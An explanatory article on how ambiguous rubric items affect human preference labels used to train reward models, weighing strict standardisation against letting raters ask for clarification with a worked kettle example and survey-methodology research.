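# Letting Raters Ask About Ambiguous Rubric Items in Human Preference Labelling

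## Preference labels, rubrics and ambiguous items

In preference labelling, people compare the outputs of an AI system and mark which one is better. Developers of large language models use these labels to train a model towards answers that people prefer, and to evaluate whether one model does better than another. The people who compare outputs are called raters, though papers also call them annotators, labellers or assessors. Raters usually work from a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. Each criterion is a rubric item, and each item has a rubric owner, the person or team that decides what it should mean. The intended reading is the interpretation that the rubric owner wants raters to apply.

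Rubric items are short sentences in ordinary language, and two careful people can read the same item differently. Under strict standardisation, every rater gets the same text and no further explanation. The alternative is to allow clarification, which means telling raters more about what an item means after they have read it, without indicating which output to prefer. Nobody appears to have run a randomised comparison of the two approaches in preference labelling, so it helps to know first how much a misread item can damage a label and whatever developers train on it.

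### From a choice to a reward model

To make a preference label, a rater reads a prompt and two responses, applies the rubric and chooses a response. The details vary between datasets, including the two public ones that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four raters compared each pair, could declare a tie, and said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response separately for overall helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the scores as the preference.

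Raters cannot judge every output that a model produces during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward r. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual link between rewards and choices, which readers can find in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model:

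P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, and a large difference in A's favour gives one close to 1. For each pair in the training data, the loss is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which shrinks as the chosen response's reward increases relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting the model as logistic regression on reward differences.

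Suppose a share p of the raters chose A in a single pair, and write d for r_A − r_B. The average loss is −[p ln σ(d) + (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))]. Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, which means d = ln(p/(1 − p)). Minimising the loss therefore moves the predicted win rate for A to the share of raters who chose A, an intuition that also appears in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). A real reward model shares its parameters across thousands of pairs and will not match this share exactly on any one of them, but the loss on each pair pushes the prediction towards it.

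### The kettle example

To see how an ambiguous item affects that number, suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle with vinegar. Response A gives the steps and warns against mixing vinegar with bleach, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Response B gives the same steps without a warning. The rubric includes the item "no unnecessary warnings", and ten raters label the pair.

Six of the ten raters take "unnecessary" to mean "not asked for". The user did not ask about bleach, so they decide that A violates the item and choose B. The other four take the word to mean "irrelevant to safety", which is the intended reading. Both responses pass on that reading, and these raters choose A because its warning is useful. The fitted reward for A minus that for B is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. The reward model therefore scores the response without the warning higher, and training against it makes the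 language model more likely to leave such warnings out.

Now let the raters ask. One of them wants to know whether "unnecessary" means "not asked for" or "irrelevant to safety", and the rubric owner answers "irrelevant to safety", without a word about A or B. If everyone hears the answer and nine of the ten then choose A, the fitted difference is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20. The sign has flipped. (Nine is a number picked for the arithmetic. How many raters a clarification really brings over is an empirical matter.)

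Common ways of pooling labels make the original error worse. Major public preference datasets keep either one rater's label or a single consensus label for each pair, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). A majority vote records the six-to-four kettle split as B and discards the labels of the four raters who read the item as intended. If one rater's label is kept at random, it is B six times in ten. Keeping every label does not fully solve this. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all the individual labels, and both kinds favoured one response about as firmly when raters had diverged as when they had agreed.

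### Why raters disagree

A split vote doesn't have to come from a misreading. The kettle pair can illustrate the four sources of disagreement that matter for clarification.

An ambiguous item has two or more distinct readings, as "unnecessary" does. With a vague threshold, the raters share a reading but nobody has said where the line falls. All ten could take "unnecessary" to mean "irrelevant to safety" and still disagree about whether bleach is close enough to a kettle to count. A difference of values can persist even when the item is clear, because people want different things from an assistant. For example, some adults resent safety advice with their household tips. A slip is a mistake, such as skimming past the warning or clicking the wrong button.

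Explaining what a rubric item means can resolve an ambiguity, or a vague threshold if the rubric owner has a specific cutoff in mind. It cannot fix a wrong click or change what a rater values.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) use a different classification in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. From a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people from annotation teams, they identify five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and identity. "Error" is a failure to follow instructions, which includes slips, and "subjectivity" covers differences of values. "Ambiguity" is any case where the instructions hold too little information to fix the label, which includes both ambiguous items and vague thresholds. Those two are still worth separating, because an ambiguous item needs a definition and a vague threshold needs a cut-off or a worked case.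 Explaining the wording doesn't help with "impossibility", where the material being judged lacks the necessary information, or with "identity", where the wrong kind of rater produced the label, for instance an AI model when the developers wanted human preferences.

Harvey and colleagues list better instructions as a possible remedy for subjectivity. This is mostly compatible with the claim that explanation cannot settle values, because an instruction such as "treat unrequested safety advice as a fault" ends the disagreement only by replacing the raters' values with the rubric owner's. That is legitimate when the labels should express a policy, but if they should measure what people prefer, they no longer do. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) draws the same distinction. It treats disagreement from unclear guidelines as noise for the researcher to fix and disagreement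 from personal beliefs as signal to keep.

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these disagreements and coded their causes, allowing several per pair. Verbosity was a cause in 38% of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, an underspecified task in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences, not from rater error.

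That conclusion leaves open how much disagreement clarification could settle. The underspecified tasks in their sample are users' prompts with more than one valid interpretation, not rubric items with more than one reading. Raters may split over length because their tastes differ or because they understood "helpful" differently, and a researcher who sees only the finished labels can't easily tell which.

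Misjudging the cause of low agreement can leave raters unpaid. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotation managers treated all low agreement as rater error, rejected the labels and declined to pay for them. If the item was ambiguous, the replacement raters will disagree too.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is how often labels match the intended reading, and agreement is how often raters give the same label. The two can differ on ambiguous items, where raters may agree on a label that doesn't match the intended reading.

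In the kettle example, four of ten labels match the intended reading before clarification, so accuracy is 40%. For agreement, count pairs of raters. Ten raters form 45 pairs; the six who chose B make 15 agreeing pairs and the four who chose A make 6, which gives 21/45, or 47%. The same sums work for the other outcomes:

| Invented kettle outcome | Raters choosing A | Accuracy | Agreement | Fitted r_A − r_B |
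| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six raters misread the item | 4 of 10 | 40% | 47% | −0.41 |
| Nine choose A after clarification | 9 of 10 | 90% | 80% | 2.20 |
| All ten misread the item | 0 of 10 | 0% | 100% | no finite value |

If all ten raters take "unnecessary" to mean "not asked for", they agree perfectly and are all wrong. Of the three outcomes, this one does the most damage in training, because the loss keeps falling as B's reward moves further above A's. A manager who looks only at agreement would consider it the best.

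Raw agreement has another weakness. When one label is common, two raters will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Suppose two raters label 100 pairs, each chooses A 80 times, and they agree on 70 As and 10 Bs. Then p_o = 0.80 and p_e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. If each rater had chosen A 50 times and they had still agreed on 80 pairs, p_e would be 0.50 and κ would be 0.60. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle any number of raters, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

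Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.268 for the preference dataset MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Both values are low, and well below the researchers' own agreement when they coded the causes of disagreement (0.59 and 0.58), even though that test was stricter and counted only identical sets of causes as a match.

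Kappa cannot detect a misreading that raters share. Suppose two raters both apply "not asked for" to 100 pairs, and their shared misreading gives the wrong answer on 30. If they make no other mistakes, κ is 1 and accuracy is 70%. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can agree with one another while systematically misinterpreting the concept. Several of their interviewees knew this but still sought high agreement, because outsiders would not otherwise accept the labels as valid. Measuring accuracy takes more work because somebody has to fix the intended reading and label at least a sample of pairs by it. An experiment on clarification that reports only agreement therefore cannot show that the labels became more accurate.

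### How far rubrics limit human labels

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a rubric's text limits what raters can do. It is a benchmark of 1,147 response pairs with expert-written rubrics. The researchers favoured pairs that are hard to judge at a glance, including many where the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two annotators experienced in evaluating language models labelled a random sample of 100 pairs, using either the human-written rubrics or rubrics generated by Google's Gemini model. Their labels matched the reference preference 92.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61.0% with the generated ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell similarly, from 83.0% to 54.0%.

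The sample of 100 pairs is small, but the gap of 31 percentage points is much larger than the sampling error, which is about ten points either way at 61%. Ambiguous wording accounts for an unknown part of the gap, because generated rubrics also often contain the wrong criteria. Across five generation methods, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that generated rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the criteria in the human-written ones, and that 54% to 76% of the generated items matched no human-written criterion.

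In one of their cases, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, which favours a response that assumes 3% and calculates. A rater who fully understands the generated item can still choose the wrong response. Asking what the item means would not correct the label unless the question led the rubric owner to notice the fault and rewrite the item.

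The 92.0% figure also needs qualifying, because a senior reviewer had already removed subjective and ambiguous items from the human-written rubrics. The figure therefore describes raters with unusually clear rubrics, who would gain little from asking questions. The researchers did not test clarification in either condition.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, offer a finer breakdown, by type of criterion. Their figures are easy to misquote, because the disagreement is between two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and not between human raters. The two models checked answers from three AI research systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria, which gave 2,793 paired verdicts, and disagreed on 21.5% of them. On criteria that called for critical analysis the rate was 27.9%. On criteria about enumeration or depth it was 14% to 15%. Criteria with a quantity in them came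 out worst, at 36.7%, but on only 30 verdicts. (The study is also a live case for kappa: raw agreement of 78.5% becomes κ = 0.53, because chance alone would have produced about 54%.)

In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked a criterion as met and Claude marked it as unmet. Random errors at similar rates would have produced a more even split, so the models seem to apply different thresholds for "met". Gemini could equally be more lenient in general, for reasons that have little to do with the wording of the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword into overlapping categories and call the analysis descriptive. It does not establish that rewriting a criterion would make verdicts more reliable, and they did not test clarification. The nearest counterpart for human graders is the disagreement among physicians on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

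### Abstract criteria and forced answers

Different readings are hardest to spot in words like "helpful". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. When these annotators disagree, developers tend to see a difference in preferences. A model that adapts to individual users may be the right response if the annotators have different values, but if they understood the question differently, developers should clarify the question.

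Repeating items does not reveal whether a rater has misread a criterion. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass any consistency test, because the answers reflect a genuine preference, but about the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools, such as interviews about how raters interpret the criteria, or statistical checks on whether an item works differently across groups. Letting raters ask about an item could reveal some misreadings with little effort. But raters ask only when they are unsure, so this would miss those who are certain that "helpful" means "informative".

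Ghafouri and colleagues are also concerned about people who have no preference to report but must answer anyway. In opinion surveys, answers shift dramatically once researchers add an "I don't know" option. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations, one annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Both counts depend on the researchers' own reading of the content, and they chose the 44 cases for inconsistency, so the proportions can't be generalised to all preference labels. They also acknowledge that a choice between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably does reflect a stable preference.

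Clarifying a rubric item does not give raters a preference they lack. If the rater in the kettle example learns what "unnecessary" means but still has no view on which response is better, their choice will be a better-informed guess. A tie option like MultiPref's, or an "unsure" button, at least keeps that guess out of the training data.

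## Strictly standardised rating and the case against answering questions

Under strict standardisation, a rater who cannot tell what "unnecessary" means in a rubric item has to decide alone. Survey researchers adopted the same rule to stop interviewers from influencing the answers. The version they usually cite comes from Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione's 1990 book on standardised interviewing.

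### Fowler and Mangione's rules

Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, and Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, both describe the strictest form of these rules. An interview under them runs as follows:

1. The interviewer reads each question aloud exactly as the survey's designers wrote it, so every respondent hears the same words.
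2. If the answer is incomplete or doesn't fit the question, the interviewer uses a neutral probe, which asks for more without adding any content. Repeating the question is neutral. "So that would be two jobs?" is not.
3. If the respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer does not define it. She repeats the question or the possible answers, or replies "whatever it means to you".
4. If the designers want respondents to have a definition, every respondent hears it, including those who never asked.

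Psychologists who administer the WAIS-III intelligence test follow similar rules. They may say "Tell me more about it", but they may not reword a question. If someone seems to have misunderstood, they repeat the question.

Conrad and Schober give an example from the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to measure unemployment. The interviewer asks whether the respondent had more than one job last week. The respondent babysits for several people and asks whether that counts as one job or more. The official definition counts it as one job, because babysitters commonly have several employers. A strictly standardised interviewer must not tell the respondent this, even if they know it. If the respondent counts each employer as a separate job, the interviewer records a wrong answer.

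The rules would allow interviewers to read the definition to everyone, but survey organisations rarely do this because definitions are long. The definition of "job" has well over a hundred words, and most respondents have an ordinary job and don't need it.

Few organisations follow the rules this strictly. Conrad and Schober found that one set of training materials for the Current Population Survey told interviewers to repeat a misunderstood question and then use only neutral probes, while another told the same interviewers to clear up misunderstandings before moving on. A small sample of interviewers at one organisation departed from strict technique 20% of the time on average. At another, the figure ranged from 4% to 36%, depending on the question. A rating project with a "no answers" policy may have similar lapses, so anyone comparing protocols needs to check what staff actually told raters.

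### The equivalent in a rating task

In a rating task, the rubric owner would settle the wording before the first rater starts, and every rater would see the same instructions, rubric items and answer options. If a rater working on the kettle pair asked the project manager whether "unnecessary" means "not asked for", the manager would tell them to reread the item and apply it as they understand it. If the question exposed a fault, the rubric owner could rewrite the item, but the new text would have to go to every rater, and labels given under the old text would belong in a separate batch.

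A help link would also break the rules. Schober and colleagues point out that optional definitions are not strictly standardised, because some people will open them and others won't.

Rating differs from survey interviewing in two ways that affect how well the rules carry over. An interviewer has to withhold explanations she could easily give, whereas a rater using a web form usually has nobody to ask. Strict standardisation is therefore the cheapest way to run a rating task, and a project can adopt it without anyone weighing the arguments. Raters also apply the same rubric item to many pairs, while a survey respondent usually answers a question once. A rater who misreads "unnecessary" may therefore repeat a mistake a hundred times that one answer at the start could have prevented.

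### Reasons for leaving questions unanswered

The basic argument for strict standardisation is that everyone judges the same stimulus. If all the raters have read the same words and been told nothing more, differences between their labels can't come from what they were told. This matters most when a developer compares two models. Suppose raters label the first model's responses before anyone has explained "unnecessary", and the second model's responses afterwards. In the invented kettle figures, the explanation alone moved the share choosing response A from 40% to 90%. A change like that could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

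Leaving raters' questions unanswered also prevents an answerer from steering their labels. Interviewers stay neutral so that their views don't bias the responses, and Fowler and Mangione objected to looser interviewing partly because it lets interviewers lead people. The risk may be greater in preference labelling, because the person answering could work for the company whose model is under test. Even an honest answerer, asked what "unnecessary" means, can reveal which response the company would like to win by saying "We care a lot about safety here", without defining the word. Researchers can measure whether answerers shift labels in practice by comparing the labels of raters who had different answerers.

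Answering questions can also make raters less independent. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, treats independence as a condition for measuring reliability in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Coders must work separately, using written instructions that other coders could also apply. Otherwise, their agreement is little evidence that the instructions are reliable. If two raters agree using only a rubric, a new pair using it will probably agree too, but if both raters asked the same manager, their agreement may depend on the manager's answers, and a new pair may not reproduce it. Independence also matters when labels are pooled, because voting or averaging cancels out errors only to the extent that raters make different ones. An answerer who misinforms five of ten raters pushes five labels in the same direction.

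Strict standardisation doesn't guarantee that raters' errors are uncorrelated, though. If all ten kettle raters misread the item in the same way without speaking to each other, their judgements are independent in Krippendorff's sense, but pooling them only makes the wrong label look more certain.

Finally, strict standardisation lets other teams repeat the procedure from the published rubric and instructions, which contain everything the raters were told. If a manager had also answered raters' questions by private message, other teams would need those messages too.

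These are good arguments against private answers, but most of them don't rule out clarification. A project could collect raters' questions, write one answer to each, send it to every rater and publish it with the rubric. Everyone would again have the same text, and other teams could reuse it. Fowler and Mangione's rules permit a definition that everyone receives. The project would have to pause or relabel whenever an answer changed the meaning of an item, which takes time. A shared answer could also still steer raters, since any hint in it would reach all of them.

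### When the rater's own reading is what matters

Researchers have a separate reason not to answer questions about a word when they have no intended reading of it and want to know what it means to the rater. Explaining the word would then spoil the measurement.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to apply their own beliefs, so the dataset works like a detailed survey of opinion, which is what a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply one belief, spelled out in the guidelines, as a social media company needs them to do if it wants a model to enforce its content policy. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they want dataset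 creators to choose one. Without that choice, the labels neither record a range of beliefs in an interpretable way nor apply a single belief consistently.

The choice between descriptive and prescriptive annotation largely determines how to answer a rater who asks what an item means. "Whatever it means to you" is an accurate instruction in a descriptive task, but in a prescriptive task it keeps the rater from learning the meaning the rubric owner intended. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in prescriptive annotation as a reason to act, because either raters have misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. In descriptive annotation, agreement can at best show how subjective the task is, and does not indicate data quality.

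Even a descriptive task needs some clarification. A rater may not know whether to report their own opinion or guess what most people would think. Telling them which to do doesn't impose a view of what is hateful. Röttger and colleagues did this in their descriptive prompt, which told people to disregard whether others would find a post hateful.

They also ran an experiment. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. An earlier project had labelled half of the posts hateful and half not hateful, always by a two-to-one vote, so the researchers had deliberately chosen posts that people disagree about. The groups differed only in their instructions:

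| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines behind a link | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question, with a short definition and no guidelines | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. Working back from the figures, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67% in the descriptive group, which is why 73.9% gives such a low kappa.)

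Detailed guidelines raised agreement greatly, and Röttger and colleagues describe no exchange of questions and answers. This is good evidence for standardised rating, because it suggests that written text alone can bring raters close together. The control group's results are less favourable. Those raters were given a short definition that required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members, which is about as much detail as many rubric items contain. They agreed no more than people giving their personal opinion, and they disagreed about much the same posts.

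The experiment varied the amount of text and measured only agreement. It therefore doesn't show whether the prescriptive group applied the guidelines as intended, or whether answering the control group's questions would have worked as well as a long document.

### What Anthropic told its crowd workers

The AI company Anthropic mostly let crowd workers interpret its main criteria, "helpful" and "harmless", as they saw fit in an early and influential preference dataset. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their goal was to evaluate training techniques, not to define either word.

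The workers chatted with a model and saw two possible responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the dataset as useful for the effort as a smaller one with more checking. They selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement.

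They did tell workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. This rules out counting a pleasing falsehood as helpful. They also corresponded with selected workers by email and in a Slack channel, to make sure the pay was fair and to let workers report problems. So the procedure was neither fully descriptive nor strictly standardised. Anyone trying to repeat it exactly would need to know whether those conversations covered what "helpful" meant.

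Bai and colleagues later compared the workers' labels with their own on about 320 examples and found average agreement of about 63%, which they call poor compared with similar projects. Guessing between two options would produce about 50% agreement. The comparison can't establish that the workers misunderstood "helpful", because the researchers had not set an intended reading. Some of the disagreement may come from different tastes and some from facts that workers didn't check. Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and they note that workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

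Measuring raters' own readings also takes many raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of beliefs about a single entry requires dozens or even hundreds of raters from the relevant population. In Anthropic's data, only one crowd worker chose between each pair of responses, and about 20 people accounted for roughly 80% of the data when the researchers identified their most prolific workers. Labels like these record what "helpful" meant to a small group of workers, so they are weak evidence of what it means to the public.

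### The move towards written principles

Anthropic took a more prescriptive approach to harmlessness later the same year. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a model trained on human feedback for helpfulness but with no human labels for harm. Instead, an AI system gave feedback on harmlessness using a short list of principles written by the developers. Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human harm labels. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of writing the principles down, because the new method also replaced the human raters. The developers also still relied on crowd workers to judge which assistant was better.

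*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) adopts Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. It recommends prescriptive guidelines when the aim is to build a moderation system, and a looser definition of hate for descriptive work. The expert-written rubrics in RubricBench are also prescriptive.

In these examples, developers specify more of what their criteria mean in advance when they want a particular behaviour, though the examples don't establish how most companies collect preference labels today. For those projects, wanting to record raters' own interpretations is no longer a reason to refuse their questions.

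### Identical words and different meanings

The main objection to strict standardisation is that identical words don't guarantee identical meanings. Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, described the standardised interview as a procedure that depends on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial parts of it. In ordinary conversation, people can ask what a question means and get an explanation. *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* (Conrad and Schober, 1996) summarises Suchman and Jordan's conclusion that fixed wording may make answers less accurate because it removes the flexibility respondents need to work out what the designers meant.

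Schober and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about buying car tyres. Someone who has bought tyres for a saloon car will understand it as the designers do, but someone who has bought tyres for a pick-up truck has to decide whether truck tyres count. If one truck owner counts them and another does not, they have answered different questions even though the wording was standardised.

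Suchman and Jordan propose standardising the meaning instead. The interviewer would use whatever words are needed to convey what the designers intended, without unduly influencing the response.

Schegloff argues in *Survey Interviews as Talk-in-Interaction* that interaction is an inescapable part of an interview, so researchers should not respond to Suchman and Jordan by trying to remove it. Part of Suchman and Jordan's criticism applies less directly to rating, since a rater filling in a web form may never talk to anyone. But the truck owner's difficulty doesn't depend on talking. A rater who reads "no unnecessary warnings" on a screen faces the same kind of uncertainty about the bleach warning.

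Standardisers reply that researchers should fix wording that people misunderstand. They can pretest a question on a small group, find the common misreadings and rewrite it before the survey begins. In a 1992 test, researchers found poorly defined terms in seven questions from national health surveys, and the estimates changed significantly when they rewrote the questions to define those terms. This supports the standardisers' argument by showing that unclear terms can affect results, although the new estimates weren't necessarily more accurate.

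Conrad and Schober agree that pretesting is essential but doubt that it is enough. It can remove a misreading that most people share, but it can't anticipate every way a person's circumstances might not fit the words, because respondents have to understand a phrase like "more than one job" and then apply it to their own working lives. After interviewing a national sample, Conrad and Schober concluded that pretesting and rewording alone could not easily eliminate the misunderstandings.

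The kettle item has the same difficulty. Suppose the rubric owner pretests it and changes it to "no warnings that are irrelevant to safety". This resolves the bleach problem, but then a response warns that vinegar may damage the kettle's rubber seal. That could be advice about protecting an appliance, or it could be about safety, since a damaged seal might let water reach the electrics. The owner can keep adding sentences to cover such cases. Röttger and colleagues note that Facebook's moderators were working with 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, and that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech can be interpreted in different ways.

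How much ambiguity rewriting the rubric can remove depends on the material. If a project asks raters to check a narrow set of responses for one kind of fault, a pilot can probably uncover most complicated cases. If users' prompts can be about anything, new complicated cases will keep appearing after the wording is final, and raters will need either permission to ask or a rule for cases the rubric doesn't cover.

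### Lessons from survey methodology for labelling

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, make the most direct attempt to bring survey research to AI developers. They begin with a standard account of how people answer questions, in which a respondent understands the question, recalls relevant information, combines it into an answer, and matches that answer to one of the options. A rater who misreads a rubric item goes wrong at the first step, and can do the remaining steps carefully but still give a label that doesn't match the intended reading.

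Most of their advice about meaning would suit a strict standardiser. They recommend simple, unambiguous wording and careful testing before the full project, including cognitive interviews, which survey designers use to find language that most people understand in the same way. They would put any necessary definition in the question itself, because survey respondents often ignore definitions behind links or pop-ups, especially when they believe they already understand the concept. Raters who are certain of a wrong reading may be just as unlikely to ask about it. The finding also raises a doubt about OpenAI's labelling interface for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, because three of the interface's questions had pop-ups or links with further information.

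Eckman and colleagues also caution that more text is not always better. Examples can remind people of things they would otherwise leave out. But when a survey question lists only common examples, respondents tend to forget less common items, and labellers sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in their instructions. If the rubric owner illustrates "unnecessary" only with warnings about spilling water, raters may overlook other unnecessary warnings.

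Some findings carry over from surveys to labelling. Eckman and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which labellers judged tweets for hate speech and offensive language, either on one screen or on separate screens. Labellers who used separate screens reported more of both, and models trained on their labels performed better. So how researchers present a question can affect both the labels and the resulting model. In another experiment, researchers offered half of the labellers a "don't know" option, and fewer than 3% chose it. If raters are equally reluctant to ask questions, a project that permits questions could receive very few.

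The advice on wording has less support. Eckman and colleagues suspect that clear questions with built-in definitions would improve labels, but they know of no research that has tested this in labelling. They also don't discuss whether anyone should answer labellers' questions. The feedback messages they propose tell people to slow down or pay attention, but don't explain what a question means. They also omit Suchman and Jordan's dispute with the standardisers, which is the part of survey methodology most directly relevant to ambiguous rubric items.

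### Explaining an item without choosing the response

Whether an answer steers the respondent depends on what the answerer says. Suchman and Jordan would let an interviewer explain a question but not unduly influence the response, and the babysitting example shows that the two can be hard to tell apart. An interviewer who explains that babysitting for several families counts as one job has practically given the respondent the answer. Her explanation is still legitimate, because it comes from a definition that the designers wrote before they knew anything about this respondent.

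Suppose the kettle rater asks, "Is the bleach warning unnecessary?" The manager could reply in several ways:

| Reply | What it decides |
| --- | --- |
| "Unnecessary" means "irrelevant to safety". | The meaning of the item. The rater still has to apply it. |
| Advice about toxic gas is relevant to safety, so the warning is fine. | Whether response A passes this item. |
| A is better. | The whole label. |

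The rubric owner clarifies by defining "unnecessary" and steers by telling the rater which response is better. Ruling on whether the warning is unnecessary is harder to classify. If raters already know that "unnecessary" means "irrelevant to safety" but can't tell how directly a warning must concern safety, the rubric owner may have to rule on a specific case to show them. With a long rubric, that ruling decides only one item, and the rater still has to weigh the others. But the responses in the kettle pair differ only in the warning, so the ruling effectively decides the label.

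One safeguard is to keep the answerer from seeing the responses. Schober and colleagues did something similar in a laboratory study where respondents answered questions about fictional people. The interviewers knew the official definitions but never saw the scenarios, so they did not know the correct answers. In a rating project, the rater could ask whether "unnecessary" covers safety advice that the user didn't request, without describing either response. The answerer might still misstate the rubric, but would not know which response the answer favoured.

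## How raters ask for and receive clarification

Suppose the kettle project allows questions, and one of the ten raters wonders whether a warning that the user didn't ask for is "unnecessary". The exchange might run as follows:

1. The rater notices that the item has more than one reading.
2. She sets the pair aside. If the website won't let her come back to it, she has to guess before she can ask.
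3. She asks whether "unnecessary" covers safety advice that the user didn't request. She doesn't describe either response.
4. Someone replies that "unnecessary" means "irrelevant to safety".
5. She applies that definition and labels the pair.
6. Someone writes the question and answer into the rubric. Otherwise the answer stays in a chat thread, and the next rater with the same doubt has to start again.

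Asking takes time, so how a project pays its raters may affect whether they ask. A rater who earns a fixed sum per pair loses money while she waits for an answer. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, avoided this by paying labellers by the hour to compare summaries for OpenAI. But they kept only labellers who met a minimum speed, so hesitating still carried some risk. Łajewska and Balog (2023), in *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search*, paid crowd workers $0.30 per item to highlight the parts of a passage that answered a question, plus $2 for each batch they finished within 24 hours. These workers still used the project's Slack channel a great deal to discuss difficult passages, so payment per item doesn't necessarily stop raters from raising problems. Neither project compared payment methods.

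### Who starts the exchange

Clarification is rater-initiated if raters receive it only when they ask. In mixed-initiative clarification, the rubric owner also offers it when they suspect a misunderstanding. This can help raters who don't know that they have misread an item, but the rubric owner needs some sign of the misreading.

Disagreement between raters is the easiest sign to collect. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to a single labeller but drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's work from a shared pool. This let the researchers show labellers where they had disagreed, and they occasionally discussed these cases in one-to-one video calls. Łajewska and Balog released their passages in daily batches, and an expert checked a random sample of those with low agreement and discussed mistakes with individual workers. Either method would detect the six-to-four split on the kettle pair,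 but neither would detect a case where all ten raters misread the item. Someone who knows the intended reading has to label some of the same pairs to find that, as the OpenAI researchers occasionally did.

Another OpenAI technique might expose confident misreadings earlier. Labellers wrote down their interpretation of each summary before they saw the original post, which revealed ambiguities they could have missed after reading it. A project could ask raters to paraphrase each rubric item before they start labelling, which would reveal the ambiguity in "not asked for". Stiennon and colleagues used the technique only on summaries, so its value for rubric items is a guess.

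Clarification that raters didn't ask for can turn into correction. During training, OpenAI's labellers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. A labeller could learn from this to predict the researchers' choices without understanding any item better. A manager who contacts only the raters with unexpected labels causes a similar problem, because raters who misread an item but still give the expected label never hear from her.

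### Who answers

The rubric owner is the obvious person to ask, but a busy owner may take a day to reply. A team leader is quicker but may have to guess. Other raters are often quicker still, but they can spread the most common reading instead of the intended one. If the kettle rater asked the other nine, most would tell her that "unnecessary" means "not asked for".

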